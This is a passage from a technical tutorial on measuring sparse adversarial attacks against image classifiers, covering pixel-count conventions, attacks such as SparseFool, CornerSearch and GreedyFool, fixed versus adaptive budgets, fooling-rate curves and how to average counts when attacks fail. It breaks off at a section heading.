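A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. Croce and Hein count a pixel once if any of the three changes. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) also favour this in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, arguing that an image is a grid of pixels and that many attacks wrongly treat each channel as a separate item. Cinà and colleagues count the channels separately, so a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 items that an attack can change, rather than 1,024.

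Changing *c* channels alters at least *c*/3 and at most *c* pixels. Against one hardened CIFAR-10 network, the σ-zero attack changed a median of 11 channels, which could be anywhere from 4 to 11 pixels. The exact number is easy to compute from the altered images, but not from the published median. Even an exact conversion would be somewhat unfair to σ-zero, because the attack minimises the number of changed channels regardless of how many pixels they are spread across.

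Pixel limits given as percentages can mislead when image sizes differ. In its tests of black-box attacks, *GreedyPixel* (2025) sets a limit of 1% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. The ImageNet limit allows 50 pixels and the CIFAR-10 limit allows 10, even though the ImageNet percentage is smaller, because the ImageNet pictures are about fifty times larger. The paper also gives the pixel counts, which avoids the confusion.

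Counting altered pixels as a percentage of the image rather than as a number can reverse which network appears easier to fool. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, report that their attack altered a median of 0.18% of the pixels for the network VGG-16 and 0.14% for Inception-v3, so Inception-v3 was easier to fool by percentage. But VGG-16 normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299. If the experiment used those sizes, the attack needed about 90 pixels for VGG-16 and 125 for Inception-v3, so VGG-16 was easier to fool by number of pixels.

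If all inputs are the same size, readers can work out the percentage from the count and that size. If the inputs differ in size, as video clips do, there are two ways to compute an average percentage. Suppose an attack alters 5 frames of a 25-frame clip and 10 frames of a 200-frame clip. The mean of the two percentages, 20% and 5%, is 12.5%, but pooling the frames gives 15 out of 225, or 6.7%. The mean gives every clip equal weight, while the pooled percentage weights clips by length. If the attacker has to do a fixed amount of work for each altered frame, the count is still needed because the total work depends on it.

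### Why a count is an upper bound

For every input that an attack can make the classifier get wrong, there is a smallest number of altered pixels, *k*\*, that is enough to cause the error. Attack X succeeded on image E by altering 12 pixels, so *k*\* for that image is at most 12, but it could be 2. The count of 12 depends on both the attack and the image, and a better attack might need fewer pixels.

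We learn even less about *k*\* from a failed attack. Attack X did not fool the classifier on image G by changing 100 pixels, but another attack might do so by changing three. Showing that *k*\* is large requires a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that no change of up to *r* pixels can alter the label. A certificate gives a lower bound of *r* + 1 on *k*\*, while a successful attack gives an upper bound.

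Finding *k*\* itself is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows manageably with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture, for example, has about 9.3 trillion sets of five pixels. Even if each pixel may take only the eight most extreme colours, with every channel at its minimum or maximum, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ five-pixel changes to test.

Attacks take shortcuts, often greedy ones that choose whichever change helps most at each step. Suppose the correct label leads by 10 points. Altering pixels P, Q and R lowers the lead by 4, 4 and 3 points. Altering S or T alone lowers it by only 1 point, but altering both lowers it by 12. A greedy attack alters P, Q and R, for a count of three, although S and T would have been enough.

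Many attacks estimate each pixel's effect from the gradient instead of measuring it. The gradient predicts how the classifier's scores respond to a very small change, so the estimate can be badly wrong for a large one, such as turning a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel partway through an attack. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine hardened CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks.

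After an attack succeeds, restoring the altered pixels one at a time, and keeping each restoration if the classifier still gives a wrong label, can tighten the bound with little computation. The resulting count may still be above *k*\*, but it includes no pixel that the attack did not need to change.

### SparseFool

SparseFool replaces the hard problem with an easier one. Instead of minimising the number of altered values, it looks for a small total amount of change, which tends to concentrate on a few values. It works as follows:

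1. Run DeepFool, the attack that looks for the nearest point where the label changes, to find a point just across the boundary between two labels.
2. Treat the boundary near that point as flat. Each pixel value then has a fixed weight, which says how far changing it moves the picture toward the boundary.
3. Change the value with the largest weight until the picture reaches the flat boundary. If the value reaches its limit first, leave it there and continue with the next largest weight.
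4. Check the real classifier. If the label has not changed, start again from the new picture.

For example, suppose the picture needs a weighted change of 4 to reach the boundary, and the three largest weights are 5, 3 and 1. Changing the value with weight 5 by 0.8 would be enough, but if it can rise by only 0.6 before reaching its maximum, it contributes 3. Changing the value with weight 3 by 1/3 supplies the remaining 1, so SparseFool alters two values in total.

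Modas and colleagues first tried a simpler version that ignored the limits in step 3. It fooled VGG-16 on almost 100% of the images while altering an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but some of the new pixel values were outside the valid range. When they clipped these values to that range, the fooling rate fell to 13%. A very low count may therefore depend on pixel values that no real image can have.

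The count also depends on a setting that controls how far beyond the estimated boundary SparseFool aims. Aiming further makes the attack faster and more successful but alters more pixels. Modas and colleagues set this to 1 for MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and to 3 for CIFAR-10.

### The one-pixel attack, with one more pixel each time

Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly improves a population of candidates. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 candidates and runs for at most 100 generations. Each generation combines existing candidates to produce 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its predecessor if it does better. The search requires the classifier's confidences but no gradient.

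Altering one pixel fooled three networks on 63.5% to 72.9% of the images in a version of CIFAR-10 that contains some distorted images. On the original CIFAR-10, using only images that the networks had classified correctly, the rates were 22.6% to 35.2%.

Su and colleagues also changed single pixels at random, which worked on 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of the distorted set. For many of those images, random search is enough to find a one-pixel change that works. It is unclear how easy this is, because the paper gives the number of random tries as 100 in one place and 80,000 in another.

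The original attack changes a fixed number of pixels and yields a fooling rate. Modas and colleagues obtained a count instead by running it with one pixel, then two, and so on until it succeeded. This count doesn't include the queries used in the failed runs. Each run can take 40,000 queries with the original settings, so a count of 74 pixels may follow 73 failed runs that used about 2.9 million queries in total.

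### Croce and Hein's search

CornerSearch, by Croce and Hein, also increases the number of changed pixels one at a time, but it reuses the results of its first step. That step tests every pixel in each of the eight extreme colours, which takes 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 401,408 for a 224 by 224 pixel picture. If one of these changes alters the label, the search ends with a count of 1.

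If no single-pixel change fools the classifier, CornerSearch ranks the changes by how much each one favours a wrong label. It then combines two of the top 100 at random, choosing higher-ranked changes more often. The best has a 1.99% chance of being chosen on each draw, and the hundredth has a 0.01% chance. For ten labels, it tests 10,000 pairs. If none works, it tries three pixels, then four, up to a cap. With the cap of 50 that Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10, a failed search takes nearly 500,000 queries.

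CornerSearch draws each combination afresh, so an early bad choice doesn't affect later ones. But it can miss pairs like S and T in the example above, because pixels that do little on their own may not rank in the top 100.

The table shows the median number of altered pixels in the two papers. The figures from Modas and colleagues are converted from percentages. JSMA is an older attack that chooses pixels by their estimated influence on the label.

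| Tested by | Images and network | JSMA | SparseFool | One-pixel attack, rerun | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modas and colleagues | MNIST, LeNet | 38 | 13 | 74 | |
| Modas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 23 | 11 | 1.5 | |
| Modas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 40 | 13 | 2 | |
| Croce and Hein | MNIST, Network in Network | 46 | 12 | | 7 |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 47 | 12 | | 2 |
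| Croce and Hein | Restricted ImageNet, ResNet-50 | | 101 | | 50 |

The first row shows how loose an upper bound can be. The rerun one-pixel attack succeeded on every MNIST image tested, but it changed a median of 74 pixels, while SparseFool changed 13 on the same network. On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack changed fewer pixels than SparseFool, probably because one or two were usually enough there, and the evolutionary search works poorly when it has to place dozens at once. Modas and colleagues ran the one-pixel attack on only 100 images because it was slow. It took 103 seconds per image on VGG-19, compared with 0.34 for SparseFool.

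CornerSearch had the lowest medians in Croce and Hein's tests, but it did not always succeed. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, it succeeded on 93% of the images, while SparseFool succeeded on all of them. CornerSearch also took about 55 times as long as SparseFool.

### Newer attacks find smaller changes

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Cinà and colleagues ran SparseFool and σ-zero on the same hardened networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, SparseFool changed a median of 69 channels and σ-zero changed 20. On another, SparseFool changed a median of 3,072, which is every value in the image, and σ-zero changed 11. SparseFool probably broke down with those settings in the second comparison, since Modas and colleagues needed only about 25 pixels when they tested it on a different hardened CIFAR-10 network.

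*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* presents a more recent attack, GRS, which keeps the number of altered pixels fixed and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. GRS uses the gradient to propose swaps, but keeps a swap only if a test on the actual network shows an improvement. The paper compares GRS with PGD₀, a faster gradient-based attack that Croce and Hein published alongside CornerSearch. The table gives the adversarial accuracy of two unhardened networks, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

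| Images and network | Pixels allowed | PGD₀ | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 5 | 23.5% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 10 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 48.2% | 3.3% |

GRS reduced the ImageNet network's accuracy to 17.2% by changing 20 pixels. CornerSearch had needed a median of 50 pixels on Restricted ImageNet, but part of that difference may come from Restricted ImageNet's broad classes, which make a wrong label harder to produce.

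GRS doesn't find *k*\* either. The paper also tested an ensemble of three older attacks, counting an image as fooled if any of them succeeded. With 50 pixels on the ImageNet network, the ensemble succeeded on 13 of 1,000 images where GRS failed, and GRS succeeded on 6 where the ensemble failed. The best available upper bound on *k*\* for an image is therefore the lowest count at which any attack has succeeded.

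Relying on a single attack can make a classifier look much safer than it is. One CIFAR-10 network had been trained to resist a gradient-based attack called sPGD. When two versions of sPGD altered 20 pixels, the network still classified 80.5% and 84.0% of the images correctly. Another attack, GRS, reduced its accuracy to 58.0%.

### A low count does not make a change hard to see

Su and colleagues limited the number of pixels partly as a practical way to hide the attack. But their attack could give the chosen pixel any colour, and on average it changed each channel by 123 to 158 on a scale from 0 to 255. In a small picture, that can produce a bright dot on a dark background.

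*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes a later attack that altered five pixels but changed each of their channels by only 19.39 on average. If every channel changed by that amount, the perturbation would have an L2 norm of about 75, compared with at least 213 for the one-pixel perturbation. The paper reports that the five-pixel result looks similar to or better than the one-pixel result, even though more pixels are altered.

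Modas and colleagues found that a single altered pixel is sometimes easy to overlook. A low count can therefore help the attacker, but it isn't evidence that nobody will notice the change.

Limiting how much each pixel may change makes the count more informative, and the attacker may need surprisingly few extra pixels. When Modas and colleagues restricted SparseFool to changes of about 25 on the scale from 0 to 255, it needed hardly more pixels than with no restriction, and it still succeeded on all 100 ImageNet pictures they tried.

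Attacks must change many more pixels under Croce and Hein's stricter rule, which ties the permitted change to the variation around each pixel. CornerSearch reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from about 88% to 2.2% when it could change 10 pixels to any colour. Under the stricter rule, the network still classified 52.4% of the images correctly even when CornerSearch could change 100 pixels.

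## Choosing between a fixed and an adaptive budget

Attack X had an adaptive budget. It altered pixels in each image until the classifier mislabelled the image or 100 pixels had been altered, which gives a pixel count for each image. The experimenter could instead have used a fixed budget of ten pixels per image and counted how many images the classifier mislabelled, which gives a single fooling rate.

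### The two procedures

With a fixed budget of *m* pixels, the measurement runs as follows:

```
fooled = 0
for each image x that the classifier labels correctly:
    x' = attack(x, m)
    if x' differs from x in at most m pixels
       and the classifier gets x' wrong:
        fooled = fooled + 1
report fooled / number of images attacked
```

With an adaptive budget, the attack has no target size, only a cap:

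```
for each image x that the classifier labels correctly:
    x' = x;  count = 0
    while the classifier gets x' right and count < cap:
        alter one more pixel of x'
        count = count + 1
    if the classifier gets x' wrong: record count
    else: record "more than cap"
report the list of counts
```

An image's required count is the number of perturbations at which a given attack first succeeds on it. For attack X, the required counts are 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 60 for images A to F, and are recorded as "more than 100" for G and H.

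In *GreedyFool*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) call the two procedures static and dynamic evaluation. *AttackBench* sorts the attacks themselves into two families. A "FixedBudget" attack looks for the change that causes the largest error within a given limit, while a "MinNorm" attack looks for the smallest change that causes any error. Researchers can measure either family with either procedure, but converting an attack to the procedure it wasn't designed for can put it at a disadvantage.

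### An adaptive budget is not an adaptive attack

In computer security, an "adaptive attack" is one designed against a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues use the term in this sense and consider an evaluation without such attacks to be of very limited use. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers designed adaptive attacks against thirteen published defences. They read each paper and its code for possible weaknesses, then usually built a new measure of error that a gradient-based attack could optimise, ran the attack, and revised it based on what they learned.

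Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before classifying the image. The gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so it gives an ordinary gradient-based attack no guidance. An adaptive attack might compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent, but still use a fixed budget of at most ten altered pixels in every image. By contrast, GreedyFool, the attack from the paper of the same name, has an adaptive budget but uses the same search on every network.

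### How GreedyFool adds and removes pixels

GreedyFool is a white-box attack with two stages. The first adds pixels to the perturbation until the classifier is wrong, and the second removes the unnecessary ones.

1. Compute the gradient of the correct label's lead over the best wrong label.
2. Select the unused pixel with the largest gradient, after reducing the weight of pixels where a change would be easy to see.
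3. Change all the selected pixels, including the earlier ones, in the direction that shrinks the lead. If the classifier is still right, return to step 1.
4. Once the classifier is wrong, restore the pixel with the smallest change and test the remaining changes at a range of strengths. If the classifier is still wrong at any of them, leave the pixel restored. Otherwise, put its change back and mark it as necessary.
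5. Repeat step 4 until every altered pixel is marked.

The required count is the number of pixels still altered at the end. When Dong and colleagues limited the change in each colour value to 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, removing pixels lowered the median count on ImageNet from 188 to 161. Both medians were measured without the visibility weights in step 2, which come from a separately trained network and by default rule out the 30% of pixels where a change would be most visible. With the weights, the median rose to 222.5, so part of GreedyFool's count comes from making the changes harder to see.

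The main comparison used 5,000 ImageNet images and the Inception-v3 network. In the results below, an altered pixel could take any colour (a threshold of 255). σ-PGD₀ is a version of PGD₀ with Croce and Hein's stricter limit on how much each pixel may change.

| Attack | Mean count | Median count | Fooled within 10 pixels | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | | | 28.26% | 38.77% | 61.11% | 78.79% | 92.61% |
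| σ-PGD₀ | | | 17.52% | 22.56% | 37.78% | 48.13% | 61.88% |
| SparseFool | 147.61 | 80.5 | 16.10% | 25.03% | 38.08% | 56.04% | 75.22% |
| GreedyFool | 62.13 | 27 | 29.60% | 42.65% | 67.24% | 82.87% | 94.60% |

The PGD₀ rows have no mean or median because PGD₀ requires the number of pixels to be set before it starts. GreedyFool and SparseFool eventually fooled the network on every image.

Dong and colleagues say their attack needs "3× fewer pixels" than the best earlier method. This is the ratio of the medians, 80.5 / 27 = 2.98. The ratio of the means is smaller, 147.61 / 62.13 = 2.4. Both attacks need hundreds of pixels on some difficult images, which raises the means far above the medians. The ratio also varies with the images and the permitted change per pixel. Across the paper's six comparisons with SparseFool, the ratio of medians ranges from 1.75 to 3.8. None of these figures is the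 typical saving on a single image, which would require dividing the two counts image by image.

The comparison also leaves out PGD₀, the attack that performs closest to GreedyFool. PGD₀ fooled the network on 38.77% of the images with 20 pixels and 61.11% with 50. Linear interpolation suggests it would reach half of them at about 35 pixels. That is 1.3 times GreedyFool's median, so GreedyFool's improvement over PGD₀ is real but much less than threefold. At the five fixed budgets, GreedyFool is ahead by only 1.3 to 6.1 percentage points.

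The paper's table of perturbation sizes lists 200 altered pixels for PGD₀ and 27 for GreedyFool. The researchers chose the 200 to get a fooling rate above 90%, while the 27 is a measured median. PGD₀ fooled the network on more than a third of the images with just 20 pixels, so the 200 doesn't measure how many it typically needs.

### The ranking at one pixel

On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with any colour allowed, the order of the best two attacks depends on the budget.

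| Attack | Mean count | Median count | Fooled within 1 pixel | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 18.51 | 13 | 4.81% | 9.67% | 23.59% | 42.06% | 67.84% |
| PGD₀ | | | 15.22% | 25.82% | 50.93% | 75.46% | 93.73% |
| SparseFool | 17.29 | 13 | 6.52% | 11.31% | 23.88% | 43.10% | 69.32% |
| GreedyFool | 5.98 | 4 | 12.41% | 29.06% | 56.26% | 79.30% | 95.77% |

PGD₀ performs better than GreedyFool at one pixel, and GreedyFool performs better from two pixels on. Dong and colleagues attribute the one-pixel result to PGD₀'s restarts, since it runs from several starting points and only one run has to succeed. GreedyFool's visibility weights may also contribute, because they keep it from changing some pixels that PGD₀ can change. GreedyFool also takes only one step with a single pixel before adding another, whereas PGD₀ uses its whole run to search for the best pixel.

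### From required counts to a curve

Required counts contain the fooling rate for every budget up to the cap. For a budget of *m* pixels,

fooling rate at *m* = (number of attacked images with a required count of at most *m*) / (number of attacked images).

The middle column below shows the results of the calculation for attack X. The last column also includes I and J, which the classifier got wrong before the attack.

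| Pixels allowed | Fooling rate among A to H | Wrong after the attack, all ten images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/8 = 0% | 2/10 = 20% |
| 5 | 3/8 = 37.5% | 5/10 = 50% |
| 10 | 4/8 = 50% | 6/10 = 60% |
| 20 | 5/8 = 62.5% | 7/10 = 70% |
| 100 | 6/8 = 75% | 8/10 = 80% |

The curve of fooling rate against number of pixels rises in steps. It stays at 62.5% from 12 to 59 pixels and reaches 75% at 60. Images G and H count as failures at every budget up to the cap of 100 pixels, so the curve can include them without a special rule, whereas calculating a mean would require choosing a value for them. The curve is unknown beyond 100 pixels.

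The last column starts at the clean error instead of zero. Cinà and colleagues follow this convention by giving an image that the classifier already gets wrong a required count of zero. Readers comparing curves from two papers should therefore check where each curve starts.

Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing such a curve with any evaluation. For an attack that looks for the smallest change, this takes almost no extra computation, since the curve comes from sorting the sizes of the changes and counting how many fall below each limit. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each point. On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues report 3.2 seconds per image for PGD₀ and 5.3 for GreedyFool. If every PGD₀ run takes that long, its five points in the table take about 16 seconds per image, while one run of GreedyFool gives the whole curve.

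The median is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%, so it can miss differences between attacks at other budgets. Cinà and colleagues tested two older attacks, VFGA and FMN, on a network that reads handwritten digits. They counted colour channels, which are the same as pixels in these grey images. VFGA had the lower median, 27 pixels against 29, but within 50 pixels FMN fooled the network on 93.7% of the images and VFGA on 82.4%.

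A single fixed budget can mislead in the same way. On a hardened CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues compared a version of sPGD with Sparse-RS, which swaps pixels at random and keeps the swaps that help. With a budget of 24 channels, Sparse-RS had the higher fooling rate, at 72.5% against 66.4% for sPGD. With 100 channels, sPGD was ahead, at 99.4% against 94.3%. An author could make either attack look better by reporting only one of these budgets.

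*AttackBench* compresses the curve into one score. It plots adversarial accuracy against the budget and measures the area under the line, which is smaller for a stronger attack. It then does the same for an imaginary best attack, which gets the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image. If *C* is the clean accuracy and *B* is the budget at which the best attack has fooled the classifier on everything, the score is

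(*C* × *B* − area for this attack) / (*C* × *B* − area for the best attack).

With *C* = 0.9, *B* = 100 and areas of 36 and 18, the score is (90 − 36) / (90 − 18) = 75%. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* still ranks attacks this way.

Cinà and colleagues' attack, σ-zero, scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet under L0. Only six implementations were tested under L0 on each dataset, and σ-zero probably produced most of the best results against which all six were scored. Its scores therefore show that it beat the other five, but not that its perturbations are close to the smallest possible.

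### Why an attack with a fixed budget can beat the curve

Suppose another attack always alters ten pixels and fools the classifier on images A to E. Its fooling rate is 62.5%, while attack X's curve is at 50% for ten pixels. These results are consistent because attack X's count of 12 for image E is only an upper bound on the number of pixels needed to fool the classifier.

An attack with a fixed budget of, say, ten pixels has two advantages at that budget. It can choose all ten pixels together, whereas a greedy search may have to keep its early choices. It can also spend all its steps, possibly thousands, on ten-pixel changes. When GreedyFool adds one pixel per step, it reaches ten pixels after only ten steps.

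It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero, which looks for the smallest change, with attacks designed for a fixed budget. They ran the fixed-budget attacks separately at each budget and stopped σ-zero as soon as its change was small enough to fit the budget. σ-zero did better in 17 of 18 configurations. In the other, on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 50 channels, sPGD had a fooling rate of 84.6% and σ-zero 82.7%.

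These separate runs also test whether σ-zero's curve is a fair substitute for a fixed-budget measurement. On six networks, at 24 and 50 channels, the rates from the curve and the separate runs differ by at most 0.6 points. Stopping early mainly saved computation. On one CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero used an average of 650 forward and backward passes per image instead of 2,000.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found the opposite ranking. With 20 altered pixels, nine hardened CIFAR-10 networks still classified 19% to 37% of the images correctly under σ-zero, but only 6% to 15% under the better of two versions of sPGD. The paper attributes this gap to σ-zero minimising the size of the change instead of trying to succeed within the budget.

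That is probably part of the reason, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The newer one gave each attack 10,000 steps, while Cinà and colleagues gave theirs 1,000 (2,000 for Sparse-RS), and extra steps may help sPGD more. The newer one also limited the number of pixels changed, whereas σ-zero minimises the number of colour channels changed. With a budget of 50 pixels on ImageNet, σ-zero beat both versions of sPGD on two of five networks. An attack's family is therefore a poor guide to how it will do at a given budget.

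### Converting one kind of attack into the other

The simplest way to get a fixed-budget result from an adaptive attack is to read it off the curve. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), which introduced sPGD, instead projects SparseFool's result onto the permitted number of pixels, *m*, keeping the *m* largest changes and undoing the others. If SparseFool altered 30 pixels and the limit is 20, ten return to their original colours, and the classifier will often be right again. Projection doesn't alter a change that already fits the limit, so the fooling rate is at least as high as the one from the curve. This rate still doesn't show how well SparseFool could have done if its designers had built it for a 20-pixel limit.

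*Sparse-RS* (2020) compares its own attack with CornerSearch under a fixed limit on the number of altered pixels, although it notes that CornerSearch was meant to minimise that number. Under this limit, CornerSearch has a lower success rate and needs far more queries.

An experimenter can also use a fixed-budget attack to find how many perturbations each image needs, by running it at several budgets and recording the smallest one that works. Trying every budget from 1 to 100 pixels may take 100 runs. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search, which needs about seven. The search starts at 50 pixels, moves to 25 if the attack succeeded or 75 if it failed, and keeps halving the range. This assumes that an attack that succeeds with 25 pixels would also succeed with 50. If the attack fails at 50 but would have succeeded at 25, the search moves up and never tries 25.

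*AttackBench* uses a search of this kind and allows each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image across all the budgets it tries. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, the fixed-budget attack APGD scored 92.9%, the same as the best smallest-change attack. Under L0, PGD₀ scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10 and 39.2% on ImageNet, far behind σ-zero.

Dividing the passes among many runs can leave too few for each. In one software library, APGD restarted five times at every budget instead of once, and often ran out of passes before it reached the smaller budgets. Under L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, this version scored about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code. A low score for a converted attack may therefore be due more to the conversion than to the attack itself.

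### When a larger budget gives a lower fooling rate

An attacker who may change up to 20 pixels can do everything that an attacker limited to 10 can do, so the best possible fooling rate never falls as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking in every evaluation that the measured rate doesn't fall either. If it does, the attack is probably flawed.

Checking that the fooling rate never falls as the budget grows is informative only if the attack was run separately at each budget. A curve computed from the number of pixels each image needed cannot fall, because an image that needs 8 pixels counts as fooled at every larger budget, however badly the attack works.

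Dong and colleagues' targeted results contain a small example. When σ-PGD₀ could change each colour value by at most 10, its success rates on ImageNet were as follows:

| Pixels allowed | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-PGD₀ | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.25% |
| GreedyFool | 0.20% | 1.60% | 8.20% | 31.24% | 70.63% |

The fall from 0.25% to 0.15% is small enough to be chance, but the rate barely changes while the budget grows twentyfold, which suggests that the search isn't using the extra pixels. GreedyFool's results show that changing 4,000 pixels could have fooled the network on most of the images, although GreedyFool isn't bound by σ-PGD₀'s stricter rule. The first row alone might suggest that the network was almost impossible to fool.

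A fall in the fooling rate can also mean that the setting on the horizontal axis is not a budget, or upper limit. Suppose an attack takes steps of a fixed size and tests only the final image. After 5 steps the classifier may label a cat "dog", and after 10 steps the image may have moved into a region where the label is "cat" again. One published fooling rate for gait recognition falls this way between 5 and 10 steps. If the attack tests the image after every step and keeps any success, the number of steps becomes a budget. *AttackBench* does this for all attacks by returning the best image found during the run, because many implementations return only the last one.

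Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking that the curve's horizontal axis extends far enough to show the attack reaching 100%, as any attack should without a limit. Two attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested on one CIFAR-10 network fell far short. With no limit, SparseFool fooled the network on only 56.4% of the images, which supports the suspicion that it broke down in that experiment. The Brendel–Bethge attack reached only 14.7% because it often failed to find a starting point. It reached 100% when the researchers started it from an image that the network already misclassified.

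Attack X's fooling rate levels off at 75%, but its cap of 100 pixels prevents the attack from going further. The experimenter would have to raise the cap to apply the check.

To check whether an attack ran for enough steps, Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first run was too short, and its fooling rate understates how often the attack can succeed at that perturbation size.

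### Limits on size and effort together

An experimenter can fix the size of the change and let the number of queries adapt, or do the reverse. SimBA keeps making queries until it succeeds. Many decision-based attacks, which see only the label, start from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong and use their queries to shrink the change. The number of queries until the first success matters little for these attacks, so researchers report the size of the change after a given number of queries.

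*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) does this for untargeted attacks on the network ResNet50. The table shows the median L2 norm for three of the attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |

Triangle Attack is better than SurFree for an attacker with 1,000 queries and much worse for one with 20,000. Reza and colleagues calculate a fooling rate by counting an attack as successful if its change to the image is below a size limit within the permitted queries. They plot this rate against the number of queries at a size limit of 2.5, and against the size limit at 20,000 queries. The median sizes after 5,000 queries imply that, at the 2.5 limit, CGBA had succeeded on more than half of the images and SurFree on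 fewer than half.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats an attack's dependence on the size limit and on the query limit separately. When both limits matter, a curve that varies only one is enough only if the report states the value at which the other was fixed.

### Limits on the average

Some attacks stay within the budget only on average. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier papers on attacks in which a trained network generates the perturbation averaged the share of altered pixels over the whole dataset. This allowed an attack to exceed the budget on a difficult image if it altered fewer pixels in others.

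The six images on which attack X succeeded needed an average of 15 pixels. Under an average limit of 15 pixels per fooled image, all six count, and the fooling rate is 75%. Under a strict limit of 15 pixels per image, image F doesn't count because it needs 60, and the rate is 62.5%. The 2026 paper uses a strict limit and runs gradient-based attacks separately at each budget. A strict limit is better when the attacker faces the same constraint on every image, such as the risk that a person notices the change.

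### Which budget to use

A fixed budget is the natural choice when the attacker faces a known limit. If a system locks after ten attempts, the useful measure is the fooling rate within ten attempts, using an attack designed for that limit. Researchers should choose the budget before they see the results, because attacks can rank differently at different budgets.

An adaptive budget is better when nobody knows the attacker's limit, or when the aim is to find which inputs are easiest to attack. It also lets readers with a different limit in mind look up the fooling rate at that limit.

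Using both a fixed-budget and an adaptive attack is the best way to test a claim that a classifier resists changes of up to 20 pixels, because either attack may find a change that the other misses. An image counts against the claim if the adaptive attack fools the classifier by changing 20 pixels or fewer, or if the fixed-budget attack succeeds with a budget of 20.

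## Averaging the count when some attacks fail

An adaptive budget gives an exact count for each image on which the attack succeeds and only a lower bound for the rest. Attack X has six exact counts and two entries of "more than 100", for images G and H. Averaging these results requires deciding how to treat G and H.

Many papers leave failed attacks out of the average. For attack X, the mean over successes is (2 + 3 + 5 + 8 + 12 + 60) / 6 = 15 pixels. This average is easy to compute, but it can fall when the attack gets worse and rise when it gets better.

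### Censored counts

Statisticians call an entry like "more than 100" censored. The term is common in medical studies, where some patients are still alive when the researchers stop following them. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) gives the example of a breast-cancer patient who was still alive when her record ended after 2.4 years, so her survival time is at least 2.4 years. Five more years of follow-up would give either an exact time, such as 3.5 years, or a higher lower bound of 7.4 years.

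Raising attack X's cap from 100 to 200 pixels would do the same for image G. The experimenter would learn either an exact count between 101 and 200 or that the count is more than 200.

Censored counts therefore give partial information. Leaving them out ignores that G and H were harder for attack X than all the other images, and treating them as exact counts of 100 understates how hard G and H were.

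### How the mean over successes misleads

If the experimenter lowers attack X's cap from 100 to 20 pixels, the attack fails on image F and the fooling rate drops from 75% to 62.5%. The mean over successes falls from 15 to 30 / 5 = 6 pixels, which looks like an improvement, although the attack does no better on any image and worse on one.

Guo and colleagues point out that accepting a lower success rate can artificially lower an attack's query count. They therefore made sure their own attacks succeeded on nearly every image before comparing query counts.

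The mean over successes can also penalise a better attack. Attack Y, which is also made up, has the same cap of 100 pixels:

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 60 | more than 100 | more than 100 |
| Attack Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 50 | 85 | more than 100 |

Attack Y never needs more pixels than attack X, and it also fools the classifier on image G, where X fails. Yet Y's mean over successes is 160 / 7 = 22.9 pixels, compared with 15 for X, because Y's average includes the 85 pixels it needed on G and X's average leaves that image out.

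Published results can have the same problem. In *ADBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) ran several decision-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a cap of 10,000 queries. On the network VGG-19, the OPT attack succeeded on 25.1% of the images with an average of 1,473 queries, and its successor SignOPT succeeded on 42.5% with an average of 2,575. These averages must exclude failures, because counting each OPT failure as 10,000 queries would alone add 7,490 to its average. SignOPT appears to need 75% more queries, but some or all of the difference could come from its successes on harder images on which OPT failed.

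### Five alternatives

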